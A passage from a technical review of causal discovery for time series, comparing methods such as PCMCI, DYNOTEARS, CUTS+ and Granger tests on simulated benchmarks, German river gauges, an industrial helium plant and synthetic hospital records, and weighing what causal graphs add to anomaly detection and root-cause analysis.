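| Link strengths that vary over time | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Noise level that varies over time | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
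| Measurement error, 1.2 times the signal's variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 40% of values missing completely at random | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Half of the variables reduced to on or off | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

Trends and seasonal cycles reduced performance the most. When the data contained them, all 11 methods had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.63, close to guessing, although two of the methods had scored no better without them. The simulated trend was steep, though, adding 50 units to the tenth variable over the record. An engineer would see it on a plot and could subtract it before searching for links. Results also varied more in larger systems, and with 15 variables a plain linear Granger method still had an AUROC of 0.82.

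Hidden common causes badly affected PCMCI but hardly affected cMLP and cLSTM, probably because the AUPRC depends only on how a method ranks the links. A false link does not lower the score if it is weaker than every true one. The result therefore need not contradict the earlier example of two plants with identical statistics, which no method can tell apart. The advantage of cMLP and cLSTM also depends on the system. On the chaotic Lorenz-96 system, hidden common causes cut cMLP's score from 1.00 to 0.52, while cLSTM still scored 0.87 and CUTS+ 0.94.

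Averaged over all conditions and both kinds of system, CUTS+ had the highest AUPRC for 10 variables, 0.75, followed by cLSTM with 0.74. DYNOTEARS averaged 0.56 and PCMCI 0.51. Yi and colleagues traced part of the neural methods' advantage to the penalty that removes weak inputs. Without it, cMLP's average score on the linear systems fell from 0.79 to 0.52.

But the neural methods have practical weaknesses. CUTS+ did worse than PCMCI when half of the variables could only be on or off, as is often true of pumps and valves. Neural methods are also sensitive to units. On Lorenz-96 with 500 time steps, rescaling every variable to run from 0 to 1 cut cMLP's AUPRC from nearly 1.00 to 0.40 and cLSTM's to 0.38. Random guessing would score 0.33. The rescaling removes no information about causes, and PCMCI's score did not change.

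### Effects that a straight line cannot describe

TimeGraph shows that a method can fail completely when effects have a shape it doesn't assume. Ferdous and colleagues ran PCMCI+ on series with four variables and 500 time steps. It found every true link and no false ones when the effects were linear and the noise was normal. With quadratic and cubic effects, it reported only false links.

Each of these results comes from a single small data set. Some of the nonlinear effects may also have been too weak for any method to detect, because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1, and squaring a value of 0.1 gives 0.01.

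LPCMCI allows for hidden common causes, and the same study shows that this can help. On linear data with one hidden common cause and normally distributed noise, LPCMCI found all the true links, and 25% of the links it reported were false. PCMCI+ found 67% of the true links, and half of the links it reported were false. When the data had quadratic effects as well as the hidden cause, both methods found only 22% of the true links.

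In *Composable Causality*, Ferdous and Gani (2026) separated the causes of failure more clearly. They ran eight algorithms on nine graphs with four to eight variables, under nine data conditions, with ten simulated records of 1,000 steps for each combination. They kept the graph and link strengths fixed when they changed the condition, so a difference in score came from that change.

DYNOTEARS assumes linear relationships, but nonlinear ones did not always hurt its accuracy. Its F1 score stayed at 0.99 when every variable passed through a square-root curve, which always rises, but dropped to 0.88 with a sine curve, which rises and falls.

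On equations from TimeGraph, which include sines, cosines, squares and cubes, the score was 0.13 with the original trends and only 0.21 without them, so the trends were not the main difficulty. A linear method can completely miss effects such as squares. For example, if a variable takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, its correlation with its square is zero.

A method's accuracy on simulated data therefore depends heavily on the simulator's equations, and nobody knows the right equations for a patient. *KarmaTS* (Li, Li and Paez-Granados, 2025) presents a simulator in which clinicians draw the causal graph themselves, with lags and variables of different types. The simulator can use neural networks to fit the effects to real records, which makes the simulated series more realistic, but the graph may still be wrong. In a demonstration with brain scans, the researchers linked regions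 whose signals correlated strongly and gave every link a lag of one step. The simulated data follow this graph by construction, but the graph is not evidence of which brain regions act on each other.

### Drift, gaps and software faults

The two largest studies differ on how much accuracy falls when relations change over time. In CausalCompass, varying the link strengths cut PCMCI's score from 0.79 to 0.31. In *Composable Causality*, a steady drift in the link strengths had little effect. DYNOTEARS still found 98% of the true links, and PCMCI found 65% with or without drift. Ferdous and Gani suggest that methods which fit the average relation can recover it when it changes smoothly. Fitting the average would not help if an effect reversed halfway through the record, because the average could then be zero.

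Their comparison of missing data is especially relevant to hospitals because it holds the amount of missing data at about 20% and changes only the reason. Six of the eight algorithms could not accept gaps at all. The F1 scores of the other two were:

| Method | Complete data | Missing completely at random | Highest values missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTS+ | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| VARLiNGAM, with gaps filled by the average | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

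Random gaps in the data did not lower CUTS+'s scores, but gaps that depended on the values did. Ferdous and Gani think its neural network poorly estimates high values that never appear in its data, although they did not test this. Removing the highest values imitates a gauge that fails at the top of its range. Laboratory tests ordered by doctors tend to be missing normal values instead, so these scores may not apply to them.

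A method designed for missing data can still handle it poorly. In CausalCompass, random gaps lowered the score of CUTS, the predecessor of CUTS+, from 0.81 to 0.49. PCMCI scored higher, at 0.66, with each gap filled by the last recorded value.

Results for VARLiNGAM also differ between studies. It scored 0.76 in *Composable Causality*, even though the normally distributed noise violated its assumptions. In CausalCompass, it did no better than guessing, even with exponential noise, which meets its assumptions. Violated assumptions cannot explain this difference, so the software or the scoring probably differs. Ferdous and Gani found a programming error in their own initial experiments that made 171 runs of one version of VARLiNGAM fail, mostly on hard cases, and raised its score in one condition from 0.76 to 0.85.

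### Sorting variables by variance

A simulated benchmark can also make a method look better than it is. In 2021, Reisach and colleagues warned that the variables' variances reveal the causal order in many simulations. Suppose A acts on B and B acts on C within the same time step, both effects have a coefficient of 1, and each variable has its own noise with variance 1. Then the variances are 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, because each variable adds its own noise to what it receives.

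Anyone can find this graph by sorting the variables by variance and regressing each one on those before it. The trick depends entirely on the units:

| Readings | Variances of A, B and C | Order by variance | Resulting graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C | A → B → C |
| A in a unit ten times smaller | 100, 2, 3 | B, C, A | A ← B → C |
| All scaled to variance 1 | 1, 1, 1 | None | Depends on an arbitrary choice |

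A method that relies on variances therefore provides no information about causes. The earlier example of pump speed and flow showed that DYNOTEARS can fail this way.

Ferdous and Gani checked their own benchmark for this flaw. Among the same-step links, 93% of the causal paths ran from a lower variance to a higher one. They then compared DYNOTEARS with two controls that do no causal reasoning about same-step links. One sorts the variables by variance, and the other puts them in random order. The F1 scores on linear data were:

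| Method | Original readings | All variances scaled to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sorting by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After scaling, DYNOTEARS was barely better than a random order. A random order scores well because time fixes the direction of the lagged links, and sorting by variance could help with only one to three links in each graph. The scores of PCMCI, VARLiNGAM and the Granger test did not change, so the unscaled data had given DYNOTEARS an advantage over them. Larger simulations would have hidden the problem. On random graphs in the original units, sorting by variance scored 0.70 with four variables and 0.94 with 32, because longer causal chains accumulate more variance.

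CausalCompass also reports results on scaled data, but scaling often did no harm there. DYNOTEARS kept its perfect score with 10 variables and 1,000 steps, although its score fell from 0.95 to 0.85 with 15 variables. NTS-NOTEARS, a nonlinear version of DYNOTEARS, improved from 0.15 to 0.98 with 10 variables. The two studies can be reconciled because the linear systems in CausalCompass have only lagged links. There is therefore no direction to infer from the variances, and scaling mainly changes how strongly the penalties act on each weight.

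Newer benchmarks therefore guard against the trick to different degrees. *Composable Causality* now includes scaled data and both controls, and records how well variance predicts the causal order in each data set. CausalCompass includes scaled data but not the sorting control. Ferdous and Gani found that TimeGraph's seasonal data were perfectly sortable by variance, but sorting still scored only 0.14 because the regressions could not handle the trends and nonlinear effects.

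### Choosing settings without the true graph

Both large studies chose each method's settings, such as the strength of a penalty, using the true graph, which a plant or hospital does not have. Yi and colleagues report the setting with the best AUPRC on each data set. They reached similar conclusions with one setting per method for all conditions, but they chose it by average score, which also requires the true graphs. Ferdous and Gani chose settings on a separate simulated record from the same system and warn that the resulting scores are optimistic.

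Default settings can make a method miss every link. On random graphs, CUTS+ found no links with the defaults in Ferdous and Gani's software, but reached F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.86 in spot checks with tuned settings. DYNOTEARS also returned an empty graph on one set of series with small values, because its default penalty outweighed every real effect. Scaling the same series to a variance of 1 raised its score from 0 to 0.49. An engineer who saw only the empty graph might wrongly conclude that the variables do not affect each other.

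## How accurate are discovered graphs on real systems whose structure is known?

Unlike simulated data, measured data don't come with a known causal graph, so researchers have to establish the graph without relying on those measurements. Experimenters could do this by changing each variable in turn and observing the others, but nobody can control a region's rainfall, and doctors can't set a patient's heart rate just to establish a graph. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) lists almost 30 data sets that researchers have used to test causal discovery. Only a few contain measured time series, and all but one of those have 14 variables or fewer.

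Rivers are a convenient exception. Water flows downhill, so a map shows which measuring station is upstream of which.

### River stations in Germany

CausalRivers contains the discharge (the volume of water passing per second) at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. The stations recorded it every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023, for about 175,000 time steps. Each arrow in the true graph runs from a station to the next one downstream, with 651 arrows in eastern Germany and 490 in Bavaria. Stein and colleagues built this graph from the agencies' station data, remote sensing, Wikipedia articles on individual rivers and manual work, then checked every arrow by hand.

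Searching for a graph of hundreds of stations at once is not feasible, so Stein and colleagues sampled small connected groups, including 7,521 groups of five stations in eastern Germany. Five stations allow 20 possible arrows, of which usually only four are real. An analyst who reports no arrows at all is therefore right about 80% of them. The average results for the five-station groups were:

| Method | AUROC | F1 at the best cutoff | Accuracy at the best cutoff |
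|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| CDMI | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| VARLiNGAM | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Smaller river feeds larger | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Lag with the highest correlation | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Causal pretraining, transformer version | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| No arrows | 0.50 | – | 0.80 |

CDMI, a nonlinear Granger method, replaces one input of a deep network with an artificial stand-in and checks whether the forecast errors change. CDMI and causal pretraining can both represent nonlinear effects, but neither did better than the linear Granger method. An accuracy of 0.85 means three of the 20 possible arrows are wrong, while an empty graph would get four wrong.

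The "smaller river feeds larger" rule compares the average discharge of two stations and draws an arrow towards the larger. It uses no timing information, yet its AUROC equals VARLiNGAM's and is higher than PCMCI's. On five-station chains, where each station feeds the next, a version that links each station only to the next larger one reached an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.64 for the best discovery method. The rule would be useless for a plant's pressures and temperatures, but on rivers it shows how much a hydrologist could get right without causal analysis.

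Hidden common causes lowered the scores, though not to the level of guessing. Where a river splits, water passing one station can reach several others, which makes that station a common cause. Stein and colleagues removed this station from each of 361 groups, leaving five stations per group, and the linear Granger method had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In larger groups of stations, AUROC can overstate how accurate the graph is. When Stein and colleagues combined pairs of unconnected groups into sets of ten stations, the linear Granger method had an AUROC of 0.82 but an F1 of only 0.48. Only about 9% of the possible arrows in these sets were real, so even a low false positive rate could produce more false arrows than true ones. A rule that combined river size with correlation and allowed each station only one arrow downstream had a higher F1, 0.55.

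### Weather, travel times and favourable settings

Stein and colleagues used the known causal graphs to choose each method's settings. They tried five time resolutions from 15 minutes to 24 hours, raw and normalised data, and in most cases two lag limits, then reported the combination with the best average AUROC. They warn that this can overstate performance. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because CDMI ran with only one combination on the full sets.

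The time resolution matters because water takes hours or days to travel between some stations. A method limited to five steps covers 75 minutes of travel in the 15-minute data and 30 hours in the six-hour data. Travel times also change with the water level, because a fuller river flows faster, but many discovery methods assume a fixed lag. Rain can also raise several rivers at once, so it acts like the unrecorded pump in the example of two pipes. Dams, canals and tides disturb some of the remaining relations.

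*Robust Causal Discovery in Real-World Time Series with Power-Laws* (Tusoni, Masi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test that does include rain. It uses river levels and local precipitation at three places in southern Germany, in samples of 500 time steps. The best F1 was 0.51, from a new method that infers causal links from changes in each series' frequency spectrum. The Granger test and PCMCI both scored 0.47. Including local rain therefore did not make the problem easy, perhaps because much of a river's water falls as rain elsewhere. The test covers only six series and one graph, so it is too small to be conclusive.

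A longer record did not necessarily help. For 42 stations around the Elbe, Stein and colleagues compared the five-year record with four dry weeks and with four weeks that included a flood:

| Method | AUROC, five years | AUROC, dry weeks | AUROC, flood weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| PCMCI | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The linear Granger method did as well with a month of data as with five years. PCMCI did better without rain, while DYNOTEARS needed periods when the flow changed. DYNOTEARS also scored far higher on these rivers than on those of eastern Germany as a whole, where more of the land is flat, so an engineer could not infer from its accuracy on one set of rivers its accuracy on another.

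Researchers can use the river map to check an arrow's direction, but not its lag or strength. *CovNovBench* (2026), which uses the same data to test forecasts, cautions that the map does not identify the effect of an intervention, because unrecorded rain, varying travel times and missing tributaries can confound the readings. A method could find the right arrow and still produce a very inaccurate estimate of how much opening an upstream dam would raise the water level downstream.

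### Training on one region's rivers and testing on another's

Causal pretraining can be adapted to a particular kind of system by training its network further on real series with known graphs. Stein and colleagues did this with groups of five river stations in Bavaria, then tested the network in eastern Germany. Its scores rose on every set of graphs, and on half of the sets it beat the best method that had not trained on Bavarian rivers.

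The network may have learned more about the properties of rivers than about how to recognize causation. The version that Stein and colleagues selected received discharge in its original units, which indicate which river is larger, and size alone gives an AUROC of 0.75. The network could also have learned that rivers rarely split, since about nine in ten stations in both eastern Germany and Bavaria have exactly one next station downstream. These regularities hold in both regions but not in a chemical plant. To use the same approach, a plant operator would need similar plants whose causal graphs engineers already know.

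A newer method, PTCD, seems to depend less on knowing the graph in advance. In *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on simulated series, some of which contained interventions. They then adapted it to Bavarian rivers and tested it in eastern Germany. As they describe it, the adaptation used only the Bavarian readings and not the river map, so in principle the network could also be adapted to a plant whose graph is unknown.

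PTCD's average AUROC over ten sets of graphs was 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the better version of causal pretraining and 0.78 for the linear Granger method. On five-station groups with a missing common cause, PTCD scored 0.79 and the Granger method scored 0.72. On ordinary five-station groups, PTCD tied with causal pretraining at 0.86. This is progress since the first river results, but even with a high AUROC, the user still has to decide how many of the top-ranked arrows to believe.

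### A helium cooling plant

*Causal discovery in a complex industrial system* (Mogensen, Rathsman and Nilsson, 2023) describes a system closer to a factory, the refrigeration plant for the particle accelerator at the European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Sweden. The plant cools helium to 4.5 kelvin, sends it to the accelerator and cools it again when it returns. The data are 233 series of temperatures, pressures, flows and other measurements, typically recorded 14 times a second, from three periods of about three days each.

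Engineers who had worked extensively with the plant drew its causal graph and marked each link as strong or weak. The graph connects subsystems, such as turbines and compressors, rather than individual sensors, so an analyst has to combine the results for many sensors before comparing them with it.

The plant is also harder to analyse than a river. The helium circulates, so the main causal path is a loop. Sensors take readings at irregular times and sometimes get stuck at one value, and the data include no readings from the helium bath that cools the accelerator. But the operators kept their settings constant within each period and changed them between periods. A method can use these changes as rough interventions, although the data set does not include the settings.

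Mogensen and colleagues do not give accuracy scores for discovery methods. They report that simple Granger tests on one hour of data recovered some of the engineers' structure. They say they can't guarantee the graph is correct, and they doubt that such a complex system has only one correct graph. They therefore advise against reading much into small differences between methods. Comparing a discovered graph with the plant's known structure can show that the graph is badly wrong, but it can't establish an error rate for discovery methods across industry.

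A purpose-built test rig could establish the true graph, because an experimenter can vary each input at random and measure what responds. Bai's wind tunnel worked this way, but Bai used it to test forecasts rather than the accuracy of discovered graphs.

### Artificial hospital records

No expert can draw a complete causal graph for an intensive care patient. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CausalTime*, deal with this by generating artificial records that resemble real ones but have a known graph:

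1. They train a neural network to forecast each series from the past of all the series.
2. They choose a graph. For air quality and traffic, it links nearby sensors. For patients, it keeps the inputs that matter most to the network.
3. They split each forecast into the part that comes from the chosen causes and a remainder, and treat the remainder as an additional series.
4. They generate new series from the network, with random noise like that in the original data.

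The third step makes the chosen graph true of the generated data without discarding the rest of the forecast. The result is realistic enough that a classifier could barely distinguish generated from real series. Its AUROC was within 0.06 of guessing. The AUROCs of four discovery methods were:

| Method | Air quality, 36 stations | Traffic, 20 detectors | Intensive care, 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
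| CUTS+ | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Neural Granger | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| PCMCI | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| TCDF | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Cheng and colleagues tested nine methods, and none scored above 0.62 on the traffic data. The same methods often score close to 1 on simple simulated equations, so realistic dynamics alone make the task much harder.

Even so, 0.82 is probably too optimistic for a real hospital. The generator assumes no hidden common causes and relations that stay the same over time, and Cheng and colleagues filled the gaps in the patient records before fitting it. The data therefore lack some of the main difficulties of clinical records. The patient graph also shows what a forecasting network relied on, and Cheng and colleagues stress that choosing it is not causal discovery. Recovering this graph is therefore a test on realistic series, but it doesn't reveal how a patient's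 body works.

### Do the best methods in simulation also win on rivers?

In simulations by Yi and colleagues, CUTS+ had the highest average score, and DYNOTEARS had a perfect score on the simplest linear data. CUTS+ also did best on the artificial patients. But on the rivers of eastern Germany, Ouyang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of only 0.56 for CUTS+ and 0.53 for DYNOTEARS. The linear Granger method, by far the oldest of the three, averaged 0.78 there.

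Poor settings may explain part of the fall, as they did for CUTS+ in some of Ferdous and Gani's simulations. PCMCI may also rank low on the rivers because the river groups have few series and a very long record. A Granger test can reliably condition on all of them, so PCMCI gains little from its shorter lists of conditions. The ranking could be different in a plant with hundreds of sensors and a few days of data.

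Ruiz, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCause*, make a more direct comparison by running the same software on simulated and river data. Their river test covers 30 five-station groups in Bavaria, with one year of data at six-hour resolution. They fixed the significance threshold and the lag limit in advance and did not tune the methods to the rivers. The F1 scores ignore the direction of the arrows:

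| Method | 97 simulated sets (DGP-Atlas) | 18 simulated sets (TimeGraph) | Bavarian rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARLiNGAM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Linear Granger | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Transfer entropy | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Lagged correlation | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

VARLiNGAM ranked first on one simulated collection and last on the other. On the river data, the methods were practically tied with each other and with plain lagged correlation.

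Even that tie makes the methods look more accurate than they are. A connected group of five stations normally has four true links among its ten pairs, so linking every pair would give a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. The linear Granger method also scored 0.57, and the others scored only 0.03 higher. Using the true graph to choose the best method for each group would have raised the F1 only to 0.65.

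These scores are consistent with the better AUROCs in eastern Germany. The linear Granger method may rank real links above false ones fairly well but still return far too many links, because a long record makes even weak correlations statistically significant.

### How many arrows are wrong?

In the Bavarian test by Ruiz and colleagues, 49 to 60% of the links that a method reported were missing from the river map, depending on the method and the kind of group. If a method linked every pair, 60% of its links would be missing from the map. The score doesn't account for direction, so some links counted as correct may have pointed upstream.

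On the rivers, agreement between methods was little evidence that a link was correct. When at least three of the four causal methods reported the same link, it was correct 85% of the time on DGP-Atlas and 69% on TimeGraph, but only 43% on the rivers, barely above the 40% for a pair chosen at random. Methods can agree on a wrong link because they all lack the same rainfall data.

Some false links would mislead an operator more than others. In a chain of five stations, one station in every pair is upstream of the other, so water released at the first eventually reaches the last. A reported link from the first to the last counts as false only because it is indirect. PCMCI+ had the lowest error rate on such chains, with 49% of its links counted as false. If those links all pointed downstream, they were all indirect links of this kind. An operator could still use them to decide where to release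 water, but not to work out the route it takes. A link between two neighbouring valleys that only share rainfall is a worse error, because releasing water in one would not affect the other.

Discovered graphs are generally less accurate for larger systems. *SC3D* (2026) found that DYNOTEARS, TCDF and a neural Granger method performed much worse with 20 stations than with 10. Missing data also reduce accuracy. On one ten-station river graph, the best F1 in *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025) fell from 0.46 with 20% of the values removed at random to 0.41 with 60% removed.

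On five stations, the linear Granger method reached an F1 of 0.65, with settings and a cutoff that can only be chosen by knowing the true graph. If false and missing arrows are equally common, about a third of the arrows it reported would be false and about a third of the true ones would be missing. With ten stations, the F1 was 0.48, and both shares would be about half.

Anyone given an untested graph of five to ten sensors should therefore expect about half of its arrows to be wrong as direct causal links. A method adapted to very similar systems may do better, as PTCD did on rivers. The estimate of one half comes almost entirely from rivers, which have few loops and a natural direction of flow, so the error rate could be higher for a plant with feedback control or a hospital. Before acting on an arrow, an engineer should check it against the piping plans or change the supposed cause and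 see whether the effect follows.

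## What do causal graphs add to fault detection and clinical prediction?

A causal graph can improve a forecast even if many of its arrows are wrong, because forecasting needs informative inputs, whether or not they are causes. A graph can also help an engineer find a broken valve without making forecasts more accurate. Researchers often report these two benefits together, but they need different evidence. Test scores can show a gain in accuracy, but trusting an explanation of a fault or an illness requires evidence that the arrows it relies on are correct.

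### Forecasting each sensor from its causes

A causal anomaly detector forecasts each variable from its parents in the graph and raises an alarm when the reading is very unlikely given that forecast. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the anomaly score of a reading y is usually its negative log-likelihood:

½ × [log(2πv) + (y − m)² / v]

In the example of one pump feeding two pipes, suppose the pump setting X is 2. The forecast is then 1.6 for both sensor Y one step later and sensor Z two steps later, each with a variance of 0.36. If a blockage in the first pipe makes Y read −1, the score for Y rises from 0.4 to 9.8. Z still reads about 1.6 and its score stays low, so the operator knows to inspect the first pipe.

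A detector that forecasts Z from Y would do worse here. It would forecast −0.64 for Z, and the error of 2.24 is almost three times the usual size. The operator would get an alarm for the second pipe, where nothing is wrong.

The graph also helps trace a disturbance upstream. If the pump surges to 4, both sensors soon read about 3.2, which is far outside their normal range. But both readings are expected at that pump setting, so only the pump is behaving unexpectedly, and the search should start there.

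In this example, however, an ordinary regression with enough data does just as well if X is recorded, because it gives Y no weight when forecasting Z. A causal graph improves the forecast only if the network would otherwise learn chance correlations between Y and Z. If X is not recorded, PCMCI also draws the false arrow from Y to Z, and the false alarm returns.

### A graph from transfer entropy

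*Entropy Causal Graphs for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Febrinanto, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes CGAD, an early detector of this kind that builds its graph from transfer entropy. Transfer entropy measures how much one sensor's past reduces the uncertainty about a second sensor's current value when the second sensor's own past is already known. CGAD computes it for every ordered pair of sensors and keeps the links above a small threshold. A graph neural network then forecasts each sensor's values, using the transfer entropies as link weights.

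Because CGAD analyzes one pair of variables at a time, it cannot remove links that a third variable explains. For the pump with random settings, the transfer entropy from Y to Z is positive even if the record includes X. With one past value per series, the transfer entropy from X to Z is zero, because the pump takes two steps to affect Z. The graph would therefore contain the false link from Y to Z and omit the true link from X to Z. CGAD's graphs from real data were also dense. For one server with 38 metrics, it kept 727 of 1,444 possible links.

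Febrinanto and colleagues tested CGAD on six data sets from two water plants, spacecraft and computer servers, using three versions of the F1 score. The point-wise F1 scores each time step separately. The point-adjusted F1 counts a whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any part of it, so one chance alarm during a 1,000-step attack counts as 1,000 correct detections. The composite F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are anomalous with the share of anomalies in which the detector flags at least one step.

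CGAD had the best average on all three scores, but the size of its lead depended on the measure. It averaged 0.74 on composite F1, compared with 0.51 for the best rival. On point-wise F1, CGAD averaged 0.49 and GDN, Deng and Hooi's learned-graph detector, averaged 0.47. GDN had the higher point-wise F1 on both water plants, with 0.81 against 0.75 on SWaT and 0.57 against 0.37 on WADI.

To find out which parts of CGAD mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. The average F1 scores over the six data sets were:

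| Version of CGAD | Point-wise | Composite | Point-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Every sensor linked equally to every other | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| No graph layers | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| No scaling of each sensor's errors | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The transfer entropy graph clearly outperformed a graph that links everything equally. But the equally linked graph is a weak baseline, since it did about as well as having no graph layers. The non-causal scaling step, which compares each forecast error with the same sensor's usual errors, mattered most.

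CGAD's forecaster is a modified version of MTGNN without the part that learns a graph. The researchers did not test CGAD with MTGNN's learned graph, though that would have been a more informative comparison.

### A forecaster restricted to PCMCI's links

A newer detector uses a stricter method of causal discovery. Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso (2026), in *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, run PCMCI on the training data and give the result to a transformer, the Causally Guided Transformer (CGT). It works as follows:

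1. PCMCI searches for links with lags of up to seven steps, on five resampled versions of the data. A link stays if it appears in at least 60% of them.
2. Each variable has its own forecasting block, which receives only the lagged readings that the graph names as parents. A mask sets all other inputs to zero.
3. The block predicts a mean and a variance for the next reading, and the negative log-likelihood gives the anomaly score.
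4. A second path can use the other variables too, but its score has a weight of only about 2%. That weight falls further if shuffling the other variables changes the score too much.

The graphs are sparse. On SWaT, PCMCI kept 533 of 18,207 possible links, or about ten inputs per variable. On the Server Machine Dataset (SMD), which has 38 metrics per machine, it kept 35 links, so at least three metrics had no parents.

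On SMD, CGT's F1 was 95.3%, compared with 94.9% for USAD, a detector that learns to reconstruct normal data and uses no graph. On the Application Server Dataset (ASD), CGT scored 96.2% and GDN 95.8%. The gap was larger on SWaT, where CGT scored 83.9% and the best competing method 81.6%. With the second path switched off, CGT's F1 on SMD fell to 94.88%, identical to USAD's, so the causal path alone did no better there than a good detector without a causal graph.

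The scores on server data probably include the lenient point adjustment. Khosravinia and colleagues mention a segment-level adjustment without giving its formula, and report an F1 of 0.91 on SMD for the rival detector MAD-GAN. Febrinanto and colleagues tested MAD-GAN on more of the machines, and it scored 0.20 point-wise and 0.92 after adjustment. With scoring this lenient, differences of less than half a percentage point are little help in choosing a detector.

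### Would any sparse graph do as well?

Khosravinia and colleagues also changed the graph inside their forecaster, which is a better test of its contribution than a comparison with other detectors. The average F1 scores over three training runs, in percent, were:

| Graph | ASD | SMD | SWaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI | 96.2 | 95.3 | 83.9 |
| PCMCI with a random quarter of the links deleted | 91.1 | 89.8 | 80.1 |
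| PCMCI with a random half deleted | 88.5 | 85.3 | 77.0 |
| Every possible link | 91.8 | 79.8 | 65.6 |

Deleting links lowered the score each time, so the links that PCMCI found contain useful information. Allowing every link also lowered the score, especially on SWaT, where each block then had 357 inputs instead of about ten. A network with that many inputs can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. Any sensible way of choosing a few inputs would reduce that risk.

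Neither this study nor the one on CGAD compared its causal graph with a random or correlation graph of the same size. For SWaT, this would mean giving the same forecaster 533 random links, and then the 533 strongest lagged correlations. The random graph would show how much of the forecaster's performance comes from having few links, and the correlation graph would show whether PCMCI's removal of indirect links adds anything. The random comparison matters because, in the traffic forecasts described earlier, random links often did as well as the road network.

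The deletion results suggest that the random graph might well score lower than the causal graph on these data. The correlation graph is more likely to match the causal graph's scores, since a sensor that is only a proxy for a cause can be just as useful for forecasting as the cause. Until someone compares the causal and correlation graphs, the higher scores are evidence for selecting inputs carefully, but not specifically for selecting causes.

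The SMD results also show that the detector may need little information from other variables. Deleting half of the 35 links leaves at least 20 of the 38 metrics without parents. If the mask works as described, the causal path has no data from which to forecast these metrics. It can only learn each one's usual average and spread, much like an alarm with fixed limits. CGT still scored 85.3%, higher than with all 35 links.

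### Finding where a fault started

Root-cause analysis is the search for the variable or component where a fault began, rather than those it affected later. A causal graph should be most useful for this task because the direction of the arrows matters. In the WADI attack on a flow sensor, GDN forecast the valve signal from the false flow reading, so the largest error appeared at the valve. A detector with the correct arrow would forecast the flow from the valve signal, and the error would appear at the attacked sensor.

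Some methods use this idea to define a fault. AERCA, which Khosravinia and colleagues describe as related work, treats an anomaly as an outside change to a variable's noise term. It learns the normal range of each noise term and looks for the one outside that range. When the first pipe in the pump example is blocked, the noise term of Y is −1 − 0.8 × 2 = −2.6, more than four times its usual size, while the noise terms of the pump and Z look normal.

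CGT ranks variables in two ways. The first compares each variable's anomaly score with its usual level. The second, called clamping, replaces a sensor's recent history with its median from the training data and measures how far the total anomaly score falls. Clamping changes the detector's inputs, not the plant, and Khosravinia and colleagues say it does not guarantee that a highly ranked variable is a physical cause.

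They tested both rankings against the variables that the data sets mark as anomalous. If the labels mark two variables, for instance, the score is the share of them that appears in the detector's top two:

| Ranking | ASD | SMD |
|---|---|---|
| CGT, clamping | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| CGT, anomaly scores | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| TranAD, a transformer without a causal graph | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| GDN | 0.34 | 0.31 |

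The improvement over TranAD is larger than the improvement in detection and could save an engineer some time. But it does not show that CGT finds root causes, because the experts who labelled ASD marked the most anomalous variables, which may not be where the fault began. If a failing disk makes a server's memory and network readings swing wildly, a detector that lists memory and network could score well while missing the disk. Neither ranking follows the causal graph's arrows upstream.

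This test compared the method only with other deep detectors. Comparing it with two much simpler methods would be a fairer test of a graph's value for diagnosis. One ranks the sensors by how many standard deviations they have moved, and the other by how early they went out of range. In many plants the earliest alarm already points towards the source, because effects take time to spread. The graph has to locate the source better than the order of alarms does to justify the extra computation, which for SWaT included more than 70 minutes of causal discovery before training.

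Tracing a fault through several arrows is also less reliable than following one, because every arrow has to be right. If each arrow has an even chance of being wrong, as the river tests suggested for small groups of stations, a trace through two arrows is right only about a quarter of the time. Feedback makes tracing harder still, because the path upstream can lead back to the sensor where the search began. An engineer can still use the graph to decide what to inspect first, since checking a suspect valve usually takes little effort.

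### Separate causal models for 98 patients

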